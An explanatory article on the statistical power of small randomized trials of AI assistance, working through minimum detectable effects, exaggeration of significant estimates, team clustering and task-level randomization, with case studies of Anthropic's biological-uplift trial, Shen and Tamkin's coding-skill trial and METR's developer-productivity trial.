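# Statistical power of small randomized trials of AI assistance

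## What is statistical power, and how large are trials of AI assistance?

A randomized trial of AI assistance measures whether access to an AI system changes how well or how fast people do a piece of work. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the system, then compare the results. The groups differ in skill, motivation and experience only by chance, so a gap too large for chance to explain is evidence that the AI had an effect. Such trials now cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, law, medicine, education and software engineering, and they increasingly inform decisions about how to deploy and regulate AI models. Some of the most cited had a dozen to a few dozen participants or teams. Chance strongly affects the results of trials that small, and statistical power is the standard measure of whether a trial is large enough to detect an effect despite it.

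In AI policy, these trials are called human uplift studies. *AI uplift* is the change in a person's or team's performance caused by access to an AI system. This change can be negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the name a misnomer because not every such study finds that people do better with AI. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, prefer "AI evaluation RCT" (randomized controlled trial), which they define as a trial that measures the causal effect of AI access or use on a given outcome.

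### What researchers randomize

A trial's *arms* are the groups it compares; the simplest trial has one arm with AI and one without. The *unit of randomization* is whatever researchers randomly assign to an arm, such as a person, a team or a task. When people work together, researchers may assign whole teams, because someone with AI could otherwise share its output with a colleague in the arm without it. They can also assign individual tasks, so that the same person does some with AI and others without, as the research organization METR did with software developers in early 2025.

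A trial with ten teams of five often provides an amount of evidence closer to ten independent observations than to fifty, because teammates share information and strategies. Kelly and colleagues list treating teammates as independent among the threats to such trials, since it understates the uncertainty of the estimate.

In a *between-person design*, each participant works in only one arm. If one expert is twice as fast as another and is assigned by chance to the AI arm, the AI seems more helpful than it is. In a *within-person design*, each participant does some tasks in each arm, so differences in personal speed largely cancel out. However, the tasks in the two arms must be comparable, and participants carry over what they learn in one arm to the other.

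### From an effect size to a minimum detectable effect

Effects on scores and ratings are usually measured in standard deviations (SD). The SD is the typical distance of scores from their average within an arm. If people average 70 points without AI and 75 with it, and the SD is 12.5 points, the effect is 5/12.5 = 0.4 SD. This figure doesn't show whether a five-point difference matters in practice. According to *Abandoning standardised effect sizes and opening up other roads to power* (2017), Jacob Cohen, whose 1977 treatise popularized the unit, used it because power depends on the sample size and on the ratio of the effect to the spread of scores.

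For working time, researchers often use the *log time ratio*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of time taken with AI to time taken without it. Zero means no difference. A job that takes 60 minutes with AI and 75 without has a ratio of 0.8 and a log time ratio of −0.22. If the two times were swapped, the log time ratio would be +0.22, the same size with the opposite sign. In percentages, the first case is a 20% saving and the second is a 25% increase.

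Any trial's estimate would come out differently with other participants. The *standard error* is the typical distance between a trial's estimate and the true value that arises from chance alone. For a difference between the averages of two arms it is

SE = √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂),

where σ is the SD in each arm and n the number of people in it. With equal arms, equal SDs and N people in total, this becomes 2σ/√N. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

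A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate and gives the range of effects compatible with the data. If the interval excludes zero, the result is *statistically significant* at the 5% level. This means that if there were no true effect, chance would produce an estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in only one trial in twenty.

*Statistical power* is the probability that a trial gives a statistically significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a trial detects with 80% power at the 5% level. It follows from the standard error in two steps. Imagine many repeats of the same trial. Their estimates scatter around the true effect in a bell curve, and an estimate counts as significant only if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose the true effect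 is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Then half the estimates fall short of the line, and power is only 50%. For 80% power the whole curve has to sit further out, so that just the lowest fifth of it falls short. In a bell curve the lowest fifth ends 0.84 standard errors below the center, so the center must lie at 1.96 + 0.84:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × SE.

The University of Virginia Library's *Assessing Type S and Type M Errors* gives the example of a trial of whether chewing gum changes test scores, with 100 people in each group and an SD of 12.5 points. The standard error is √(12.5²/100 + 12.5²/100) = 1.77 points, and 2.8 times that is 4.95 points (our arithmetic). The library's software calculation gives a power of 0.80 for a true difference of 5 points, which agrees with the rule. Five points is 0.4 SD, so a between-person trial needs about 200 people to detect an effect of that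 size with 80% power.

The rule is an approximation. For an effect of 0.5 SD, the study notes *Sample size and design for continuous outcomes* use it to get a total of about 125 people. A *t*-test calculation in *Bloom* (2025), a study of a language-model tool for changing people's habits, gives 128. The gap widens as trials shrink. For very small samples, the notes advise using the *t* distribution, which has heavier tails than the bell curve, so the true multiple is larger than 2.8.

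*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) recommends that researchers who cannot choose their sample size calculate the minimum detectable effect from it. If that effect is unrealistically large, they have grounds to ask for more participants or a more sensitive design before they begin. *Bloom* had 54 participants, and its minimum detectable effects, calculated from the sample size alone, were 0.78 SD for a difference between two conditions and 0.39 SD for a change within persons. The 2.8 rule gives 0.76 and 0.38 (our arithmetic, assuming equal arms). The within-person figure is half as large, which shows the appeal of comparing people with themselves, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The smaller one concerns improvement during the study rather than the difference between work with and without AI, and its unit is the SD of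 individual changes, not of scores.

### Why power belongs to the design

The 2.8 rule does not use the trial's result, but researchers often calculate power after a trial by substituting the observed effect for a hypothesized one. *Misplaced Confidence in Observed Power* (Rafi, 2019) critiques an example from medicine, a trial of the antidepressant escitalopram in heart patients. At the design stage, the trial's researchers estimated that 300 participants would give 70% power for a 10% difference between groups and 96% for a 15% difference, which is a proper use of power. After collecting the data, they calculated power from the observed hazard ratio of 0.69 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.96, p = 0.03) and reported that the test had 89.7% power.

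Rafi objects that nobody knows whether 0.69 is the true ratio. Observed power also adds no information, because it is determined by the p-value. A result with p exactly 0.05 has an observed power of 50% whatever the trial's size. By the standard formula, p = 0.03 corresponds to about 58% (our arithmetic, using the bell curve), so the 89.7% must come from some other calculation. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) points out that an unsatisfyingly large p-value always comes with low observed power, whether or not a real effect exists. Citing low observed power to excuse a disappointing result therefore only restates the p-value.

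Calculating a trial's power from the effect it observed is most misleading for small trials, because their estimates vary widely and an estimate that is high by chance makes the trial look well powered. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) offers a better way to judge finished studies, which is to calculate power from the reported sample size for each of a range of plausible true effects. The flawed practice is well established in fields close to AI assistance. *Evolution of statistical analysis in empirical software engineering research* (2017), a review, found only power analyses of this after-the-fact kind, though its search tool probably missed some. *Bloom* computes its minimum detectable effects correctly, but then infers from the large improvements it observed that it had enough power to find them.

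Calculating power from the design still requires a hypothesized effect, which hopeful researchers tend to overestimate. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, suggest thinking about how the effect varies among people before thinking about the average. If AI cuts working time by 40% for a quarter of participants and does nothing for the rest, the average saving is 10% (our arithmetic), and a trial designed to detect a 40% average saving would be far too small.

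### How large the trials are

No census of trials of AI assistance exists. The best available figures come from Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 researchers in July and August 2025 about 16 studies of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Fifteen of the 16 were randomized trials with at least two arms. They had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. Six concerned biology or biological risk.

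A trial that splits 110 people equally between two arms, with each person in only one arm, has a minimum detectable effect of 5.6/√110, or about 0.53 SD. With 5,000 people, the minimum is about 0.08 SD (our arithmetic, from the 2.8 rule). The median trial would therefore probably miss an effect smaller than half a standard deviation unless it collected more data from each participant, for instance by giving each person several tasks.

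The median of 110 comes from 16 studies by researchers who were reachable and willing to talk, which limits how far it generalizes. Paskov and colleagues searched Google Scholar for articles from January 2023 to June 2025 and found 106, of which ten met their criteria. They wrote to the ten articles' lead or corresponding authors, to experts at four AI developers whose published model documentation mentioned an uplift study, and to researchers whose other studies were known to two senior members of the team. Each interviewee then suggested one or two more people (snowball sampling). Of the 53 people approached, 16 agreed, 14 of them at US institutions and only one at an AI company. Company trials are therefore nearly absent, though the sample does include three studies that will probably never be published. All the trials were complete or under way by the summer of 2025. Most took whichever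 participants they could get through partner organizations, social media or targeted outreach, and interviewees named recruiting specialists as a central constraint. RAND, the research institute behind the study, first released it in March 2026 as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, in a working-paper series that does not guarantee formal peer review.

A sample of 110 is small by the standards of Kelly and colleagues, whose 2026 framework sets out 33 guidelines for trials of this kind. The guidelines have not yet been pilot tested or systematically reviewed by other researchers. Where a field has no record of typical effects, they advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 SD. At the 5% level, a two-arm trial of 110 people has roughly 35% power to detect the lower figure and 55% to detect the higher (our arithmetic). Kelly and colleagues also want a stricter threshold, 0.005 instead of 0.05,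 for new causal claims about AI, because they think false positives in a young field set bad precedents. The stricter threshold raises the smallest effect a trial can detect with 80% power from 2.8 to about 3.65 standard errors. A between-person trial then needs about 330 people instead of 200 to detect 0.4 SD, and about 590 instead of 350 to detect 0.3 SD (our arithmetic). They estimate that testing whether AI helps one group more than another takes about four times the sample needed to test the average effect, and they ask researchers to say openly when a trial is too small for it.

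To illustrate low power, they write that a study with 30 participants per condition has less than 20% power to detect an effect of 0.4 SD. That figure needs correcting. By our arithmetic, the power is about 33% at the conventional 5% level and about 10% at their own 0.005 threshold. Their warning that such a trial will substantially overestimate the effects it does detect holds at either threshold. With 30 people per arm, the standard error is 0.26 SD, so an estimate has to exceed about 0.5 SD to be significant at the 5% level. If the true effect is 0.4 SD, every significant estimate in the right direction is too large.

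Disagreement between graders also lowers power, and many trials of expert work rely on human graders. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a code-quality rubric with an intraclass correlation below 0.6, which means that less than 60% of the variation in grades reflects real differences between pieces of work and the rest is noise. They ask for a minimum such as 0.70, with graders who calibrate their standards together before grading and don't know which arm each piece of work came from. Random noise in the grades multiplies an effect measured in SDs by the square root of the reliability, so at 0.6 a true effect of 0.5 SD appears as 0.39. The required sample grows by two thirds, since 1/0.6 is about 1.67, and a trial of 110 people graded this way has the power of a trial of 66 with perfect grades (our arithmetic, assuming that the noise is unrelated to the arm).

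## What can a trial with only a few people or teams in each arm detect?

A between-person trial of 110 people can detect an effect of about half a standard deviation. Many trials of AI assistance have much smaller arms, and their minimum detectable effects are two to three times as large.

| People per arm | Minimum detectable effect by the 2.8 rule (SD) | Minimum detectable effect with the *t* distribution (SD) | Smallest estimate that reaches significance (SD) |
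|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.40 | 1.51 | 1.07 |
| 12 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| 17 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 26 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

We calculated these figures for a two-sided test at the 5% level, with equal arms and one score per person. A trial with 12 people per arm reliably detects an effect of 1.2 SD but often misses smaller ones. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.2 SD means that the average person using AI scores higher than 88% of people working without it. The last column also gives the distance from the estimate to either end of its 95% confidence interval.

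The two middle columns differ because the 2.8 rule treats the SD as known, whereas researchers estimate it from the same few people. That estimate is typically off by about 19% with 8 people per arm and about 6% with 64 (our arithmetic). When the estimate is too low, the standard error is too small and a chance difference can look significant. If researchers with 8 people per arm kept the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, about 7% of trials of a useless tool would give a significant result, instead of 5%. The *t* distribution corrects for this by raising the threshold to 2.14. The allowance for 80% power also grows slightly, from 0.84 to 0.87, so the multiple rises from 2.8 to about 3.0. With 64 people per arm, the correction is very small.

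To convert a row of the table into working time, we have to assume how much people's times vary. Suppose the logarithms of their times have an SD of 0.5, so that someone one SD slower than the typical participant takes 1.65 times as long. With 12 people per arm, the minimum detectable effect is then 1.20 × 0.5 = 0.60 on the log scale, a time saving of 45%. With 26 per arm it is 0.40, a saving of 33%. If the SD is 0.3 instead, the minimum detectable savings fall to 30% and 21% (our arithmetic). With an SD of 0.5, a tool that cut a ten-hour job to seven hours would go undetected in about six out of ten trials with 12 people per arm.

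Small arms can also differ noticeably by chance before anyone uses the AI. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI*, tested PowerGPT, a language-model tool that calculates sample sizes for clinical trials. Seventeen people used it, and 18 worked with textbooks, ordinary software and web searches. Only 2 of the 17 had used power-analysis software before, compared with 8 of the 18 in the other arm. If that experience helped, the imbalance made the tool look worse than it is. The confidence interval accounts for such chance differences, which is one reason it is so wide in a small trial.

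### Pass-or-fail outcomes

Some trials record only whether each participant succeeded, which discards information because someone who narrowly failed counts the same as someone who made no progress. If scores follow a bell curve and the effect is modest, a pass mark that half the participants reach keeps 64% of the information in the scores, so the trial needs 57% more people than one that analyzes the scores themselves. A pass mark that one in five reaches keeps about half the information, and one that one in twenty reaches keeps less than a quarter (our arithmetic).

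Researchers can compare pass rates in very small trials using Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways of dividing the passes between the arms. Suppose 2 of 10 people pass without AI and 7 of 10 pass with it. There are 184,756 ways to pick which ten of the 20 people form the control arm. In 6,446 of them, or 3.5%, the control arm contains two or fewer of the nine passes. A gap at least this large in the other direction is equally likely, so the p-value is 0.07. A rise in the observed pass rate from 20% to 70% is therefore not significant at the usual 0.05 level. With 8 passes in the AI arm instead of 7, p is 0.02.

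Recording only whether each person passed or failed can cut a small trial's power roughly in half. With 10 people per arm and true pass rates of 20% and 70%, a trial that compares pass rates has only 43% power. If passing means scoring above a cutoff, and the scores follow a bell curve, the same improvement is a shift of 1.37 SD, which a *t*-test on the scores would detect with 82% power (our arithmetic).

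A pilot study in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) recorded both a pass/fail outcome, task completion, and a continuous one, working time. Twenty programmers had 35 minutes to attempt two coding tasks, and 90% of those with an AI assistant finished, compared with 60% of those without. If each arm had ten people, 9 finished in one and 6 in the other, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.30 (our arithmetic). The difference in working time between the same two groups was significant (p = 0.03). A pass rate is the right measure when the decision depends on success, but researchers can still collect a graded score alongside it.

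### Why team members add less than their number suggests

Teammates tend to get similar scores. Here the intraclass correlation, which also measures agreement between graders, is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between teams. The *design effect* shows how much this similarity costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation,

where m is the number of people in each team. Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide as much information. If the correlation is zero, nothing is lost. If it is one, a team of five provides no more information than one person.

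In a trial with 8 teams of 4 in each arm (64 people in all) and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 32 people in each arm provide about as much information as 13 people working alone. The minimum detectable effect is 1.2 SD of individual scores, compared with 0.7 if all 64 people had worked alone. If the researchers recruited another 64 people, doubling the size of each team would lower the minimum only to 1.1 SD, whereas doubling the number of teams would lower it to 0.8 (our arithmetic, with the *t* distribution applied to team averages). If each team hands in one joint piece of work, there are no individual scores, and the sample size is the number of teams.

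The same formula applies when each person answers several questions, because one person's answers resemble each other. Everyone in the PowerGPT trial had eight questions, and the intervals that Lu and colleagues report match a calculation that treats all the answers as independent. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1, and every interval becomes 1.76 times as wide (our arithmetic, ignoring unanswered questions). The interval for the 38.7-point gain in the accuracy of sample-size calculations widens from 27.9 to 49.6 percentage points to about 20 to 58, which is still clearly positive. The interval for the gain in choosing the right statistical test was 3.9 to 20.0 points and becomes about −2 to 26, which includes zero. The extra questions still add information, but less than the same number of answers from new people would.

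### How weak trials overstate the effects they find

When a trial with low power gives a significant result, the estimate is usually too large. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes how to work out the size of this problem. The researcher assumes a true effect, based on evidence from outside the trial, and imagines repeating the trial many times. The researcher then takes the repeats that reach significance and calculates the *exaggeration ratio*, which is the average size of their estimates divided by the true effect, and the share of their estimates that point in the wrong direction (sign errors).

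A trial with 12 people per arm has a standard error of 0.41 SD, so an estimate has to exceed 0.80 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.4 SD, the upper end of the range that Kelly and colleagues suggest planning for, about one trial in six will produce an estimate that large. Those significant estimates will average 1.02 SD, 2.5 times the true effect.

| People per arm | True effect (SD) | Power | Average significant estimate (SD) | Exaggeration ratio | Sign errors |
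|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2 | 8% | 0.98 | 4.9 | 9% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 17% | 1.02 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 12 | 0.8 | 50% | 1.13 | 1.4 | under 0.1% |
| 26 | 0.2 | 11% | 0.68 | 3.4 | 3% |
| 26 | 0.4 | 30% | 0.72 | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 26 | 0.8 | 82% | 0.89 | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

With 12 people per arm, a statistically significant estimate averages about 1 standard deviation (SD) whether the true effect is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 SD, so readers can learn very little about the true effect from the size of the estimate. We calculated these figures using the normal distribution instead of the *t* distribution.

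Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and sign errors when it is below 10%. At 80% power the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. Both problems depend on the size of the effect relative to the standard error, so a large sample doesn't prevent them when the effect is tiny. For example, a study of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a girl as their first child (p = 0.015). Differences in other research on sex ratios are mostly around one point or less. If the true difference were 0.3 points, about 40% of significant results from such a study would have the wrong sign, and the estimates would average 25 times the truth. Trials of AI assistance look for much larger effects, so exaggeration is usually a greater danger for them than sign errors.

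If the assumed effect comes from the trial itself, the calculation has the same flaw as observed power. Gelman and Carlin also advise against taking it from a pilot study, since interesting pilot results are likely to overstate the effect. They advise against using the smallest effect that would matter in practice too, since the real effect may be smaller.

In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), Gelman writes that he recommends these calculations to others but would not typically use them himself, because he doesn't want to summarize evidence by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, given how firmly the 2014 article recommends them both before and after data collection. The exaggeration comes from paying attention only to significant results. If researchers would have published a trial's estimate whatever it was,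 and readers would have taken equal notice, the estimate is right on average, however imprecise. The exaggeration ratio is therefore a correction to keep in mind when a result became known because it was significant.

### Anthropic's acquisition-planning trial

In May 2025, Anthropic published a small uplift trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports the tests Anthropic ran on the models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July survey of seven AI companies, listed no such trial at the other six.

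The trial measured how much the models helped people draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 participants, recruited through two contracting firms, who worked for up to two days. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. Average scores were 25% ± 13% in the control group, 63% ± 13% with Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% with Sonnet 4. Anthropic divided each model's average by the control average, which gave an uplift of 2.53× for Opus 4 and 1.70× for Sonnet 4. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8× would keep the risk acceptable and that 5× or more would add significant risk.

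Anthropic does not define the ± in its account of the trial, and the strength of the evidence depends on what it means. The next table gives 95% intervals under three possible meanings. We calculated them using Fieller's method, a standard technique for the ratio of two averages, and assumed nine people per group who worked independently.

| If the ± is | Opus 4 minus control (points) | Opus 4 divided by control | Sonnet 4 divided by control |
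|---|---|---|---|
| the SD of individual scores | 25 to 51 | 1.8 to 4.1 | 1.2 to 2.7 |
| a 95% margin on each average | 21 to 55 | 1.6 to 4.9 | 1.0 to 3.3 |
| the standard error of each average | −1 to 77 | 1.0 upwards, no limit | 0.6 upwards, no limit |

On the first two readings, Opus 4 clearly helped, and the 38-point difference is so far above the threshold for statistical significance that there is little concern that the trial exaggerates the effect. On the third, the difference falls just below the threshold, so the trial would be only weak evidence that Opus 4 helped at all.

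Anthropic cared about whether the uplift was below 2.8×, and the Opus 4 result doesn't settle that, however the ± is read. Much of the uncertainty comes from the control group's average, which is the denominator of the ratio. If that average had been 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been exactly 2.8. If the ± is the SD, the standard error of the average is about 4 points, so chance alone could easily have produced a difference of 2.5 points.

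Opus 4's result of 2.53 was on the acceptable side of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the "ASL-3" capability threshold, at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that company policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, and also when Anthropic cannot yet show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with the stronger protections while saying that it did not know whether the model needed them. Under a rule like this, an imprecise trial leads to more caution, so a trial with nine people per group was enough to inform the decision even though it could not measure the uplift well.

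Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 bar. The trial alone supports this only if the ± is a standard deviation, and even then only narrowly, because the interval's upper end is 2.7. The participants also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic had other evidence, including tests in which Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4.

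### Shen and Tamkin's trial of coding skill

Shen and Tamkin used larger groups and planned their trial around statistical power. They tested whether programmers who use AI learn less about an unfamiliar tool. Fifty-two programmers, 26 in each arm, had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Both arms could search the web, and one also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on the library without AI. The result applies to a chat assistant that was already dated by 2026, and Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need less human participation, to impair learning at least as much.

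In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the quiz, an effect of 0.74 SD (p = 0.01). We calculate a 95% interval of about 1 to 7 points, or 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The trial is therefore good evidence that this kind of AI use reduced learning, but the reduction could be slight or very large. The result is consistent with a true effect of 0.4 SD as well as one of 0.74 SD. At 0.4 SD, a trial of this size would have 30% power, and its statistically significant estimates would average 0.72 SD, almost exactly the observed effect. At 0.74 SD, power would be about 75%, and the estimate would need little correction.

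How much to discount it depends on whether a null result would have received the same attention. Shen and Tamkin registered the study and submitted the quiz's grading rubric in advance, which limits their freedom to search for a significant result. They also report the outcome that was not significant. Later writers may be less careful with the number. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI and practice habits, uses the trial as its "causal anchor" and quotes the effect of 0.738 SD and the p-value, but not the width of the interval. It also describes the effect as a 17% reduction. In Anthropic's summary of the trial, the averages are 50% and 67%, which is a gap of 17 percentage points and a reduction of about a quarter. (The 4.15 points in the paper are 15% of the quiz, so the published figures do not quite agree.)

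The trial's pilot gave much larger estimates than the main trial. Among the pilot's 20 people, the AI group scored 1.7 SD lower on the quiz and finished significantly faster, by 1.11 SD. With ten people per arm, an estimate had to be at least about 0.94 SD to be significant (our arithmetic). Shen and Tamkin expected the pilot to have overstated the quiz effect, so they planned the main trial around half of it, 0.85 SD, which gives about 85% power with 26 people per arm. The main trial's quiz estimate was lower still, and the time saving shrank to about 0.24 SD (our arithmetic from p = 0.39). Chance could explain these drops, but so could a change to the trial. After the pilot, Shen and Tamkin added hints about Python syntax because people without AI had lost time on problems unrelated to the new library.

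The main trial leaves the effect of AI on working time uncertain. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, and we calculate from the p-value an interval from roughly seven minutes faster to three minutes slower. The group without AI averaged about 23 minutes, so a saving of more than a quarter remains possible. Shen and Tamkin rightly write that they cannot conclude that AI made people faster or slower. They also attribute the lack of a speedup to the time some participants spent composing questions to the assistant, up to 11 minutes in total. That may well have slowed those participants, but the trial did not establish that there was no average speedup.

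The most detailed findings come from the fewest people. Shen and Tamkin sorted participants in the AI arm into six patterns of use, with average quiz scores from 24% to 86%. The two highest-scoring patterns included only five people in total. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the scores may reflect who chose to ask for explanations as much as any benefit from asking. The patterns are hypotheses for later trials to test, for instance by randomly assigning people to use the assistant in different ways.

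A trial also loses power when people in the control arm use AI anyway. In two earlier pilots on another recruitment platform, with 39 and 107 people, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the no-AI group used AI in the first and about 25% in the second. By our arithmetic, if a quarter of the control arm gets the full effect of AI, the measured difference shrinks by a quarter and the trial needs 1.8 times as many people for the same power. At 35%, it needs 2.4 times as many. Shen and Tamkin then changed platforms and used screen recordings to check compliance, which probably raised power more than recruiting modestly more people would have.

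*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a later trial of similar size that found an effect in the same direction. In it, 29 students worked on programming tasks with AI and 26 without it. The AI group took 16.4 minutes on average, against 24.1 for the other group. Immediately afterwards, 14 of the 29 students who used AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 22 of the 26 who didn't. Although this is a pass-or-fail outcome, the gap is large enough to be significant with an exact test (p = 0.01, our arithmetic). Its 95% interval is still wide, from about 13 to 59 percentage points.

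## How much does it help to give each person many tasks?

With one score per person, a trial with eight people per arm reliably detects only effects of about 1.5 SD or more. Researchers who can't find more experts can give each expert more tasks. In a trial for METR, for example, 16 software developers completed 246 tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

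Each developer worked on a large open-source project (one whose code is public) that they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed real bug fixes and new features they wanted to complete, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided whether to allow AI on each task, nearly always with a simulated coin flip. AI was allowed on 136 tasks and disallowed on 110, and the average task took two hours. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, so the result reflects the tools of that time.

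Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Becker and colleagues show the 95% interval only in a plot, but a summary with the same title on the website np hard gives it as +2% to +39%. By our calculation, the midpoint of that interval on the log scale is 19%, which matches the published estimate.

### Why METR asked for forecasts

The 19% comes from a regression that compares tasks of similar expected length:

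log Tᵢ = α + β·AIᵢ + δ·log Fᵢ + εᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the time that task i took, AIᵢ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, Fᵢ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and εᵢ is the variation that the forecast and the arm don't explain. For two tasks with the same forecast, β is the log of the ratio of the time with AI allowed to the time without. The estimate of β is about 0.175, and e^0.175 = 1.19, so tasks took about 19% longer when AI was allowed.

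The developers' tasks ranged from minutes to hours of work. In a plain comparison of the two arms, all of that variation counts as noise. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts accounts for part of it, which makes the estimate more precise. The adjustment adds no bias because developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the flip could not influence them.

A measurement taken after randomization would not be safe to adjust for in the same way. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed (p = 0.16). If that difference is real, adjusting for the amount of code would compare tasks that AI had made longer with tasks that had always been long, and could hide part of AI's effect on working time.

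To improve precision, the forecasts only had to be longer for the tasks that took longer. If every developer underestimated every task by a third, α would absorb the error. Becker and colleagues report correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. If the correlation is also 0.6 on the log scale, the forecasts removed 36% of the variance. Without them, METR would have needed about 384 tasks for the same precision, or some 280 more hours of developers' work. With 246 tasks and no forecasts, the same 19% estimate would have had an interval of about −2% to +44%, which includes zero (our arithmetic).

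The forecasts also corrected for a chance imbalance between the arms. The raw average time was 34% higher with AI allowed, but the developers had forecast that those tasks would take slightly longer even without AI, at 116 minutes on average compared with 106 for the tasks in the other arm. Becker and colleagues attribute the drop from 34% to 19% to this imbalance, but it probably explains only part of the drop. If time rises in proportion to the forecast, a 9% imbalance reduces 34% only to about 22% (our arithmetic). The rest may come from using the logarithm of time, which gives a few very long tasks less weight than a plain average does.

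### The precision of 246 tasks

The trial's precision can be calculated from its 95% interval, which runs from +2% to +39%, or from 0.020 to 0.329 on the log scale. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is (0.329 − 0.020)/3.92 = 0.079. With arms of 136 and 110 tasks, this implies that the unexplained variation in log time has an SD of about 0.62. A task one SD slower than forecast therefore takes 1.86 times as long as forecast. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.079 = 0.22 on the log scale, which means tasks taking 25% longer or 20% less time. These calculations are all ours.

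The next table compares this with between-person trials of the same 16 developers, eight in each arm. In its middle rows, the developers do as many tasks as in METR's trial, but each works in only one arm. The precision of such a trial depends on how much developers differ, for instance in whether they habitually overrun their forecasts or finish early.

| Design | Smallest detectable increase in time | Smallest detectable saving |
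|---|---|---|
| One task per developer, each developer in one arm | 155% | 61% |
| About 15 tasks per developer, each developer in one arm, 30% of the unexplained variance due to differences between developers | 73% | 42% |
| The same, with 10% due to differences between developers | 45% | 31% |
| METR's design, with each task randomized | 25% | 20% |

We calculated the between-person figures from the *t* distribution, with an SD of 0.62 and forecasts for every task. We also assumed that AI has the same effect on every developer.

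Giving each developer 15 tasks instead of one helps a great deal, whether people or tasks are randomized. Randomizing tasks also removes most of the noise from differences between developers. When people are randomized, all 15 of a developer's tasks fall in one arm, so even small differences between developers matter. If those differences make up 10% of the variance, the design effect is about 2.4, and the 246 tasks provide only as much information as about 100 independent ones.

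In METR's trial these differences were probably small. Becker and colleagues found that which developer did a task explained very little once the regression included the forecast. By our arithmetic, if there were no such differences, even the between-person trial could detect a 27% increase or a 21% saving, almost as well as METR's design. Much of METR's precision therefore came from the number of tasks and the forecasts. But nobody could have known in advance that the forecasts would account for so much of the variation between people, and randomizing each task would have protected the trial's precision if they hadn't.

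The coin flips left some developers with uneven splits. One did nine tasks with AI allowed and two without, according to the counts in the first version of Becker and colleagues' paper. This has little effect on precision, since comparing each developer's tasks only with that developer's other tasks would raise the standard error by about 3% (our calculation from those counts).

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 96 Google engineers each did the same task, some of them with the company's internal AI features from the summer of 2024. AI reduced the time by an estimated 21%, though Paradis and colleagues call the confidence interval large. If the engineers' times had varied as much as those in METR's trial, a trial of this size could reliably detect only savings of about 30% or more (our arithmetic, assuming equal arms).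 Their times probably varied less, since everyone did the same task. But by giving each person many tasks, METR got two and a half times as many observations from a sixth as many people.

Adding more tasks would increase precision further, but each gain would take more work than the last. To detect a 10% saving with 80% power, METR's design would need about 1,080 tasks, or 68 per developer. At two hours each, that is about 2,200 hours of work, compared with about 490 in the actual trial (our arithmetic). Even that many tasks would not show whether the result holds for other developers, which depends on how much the effect varies from person to person.

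### Which of METR's findings is secure

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, which is −0.274 on the log scale. The estimate of +0.175 is 5.7 standard errors from that forecast but only 2.2 from zero (p = 0.03). The standard error would have to be almost three times as large for the data to be compatible with the forecast, but only 13% larger for them to be compatible with no effect (our arithmetic, treating the forecast as a fixed number).

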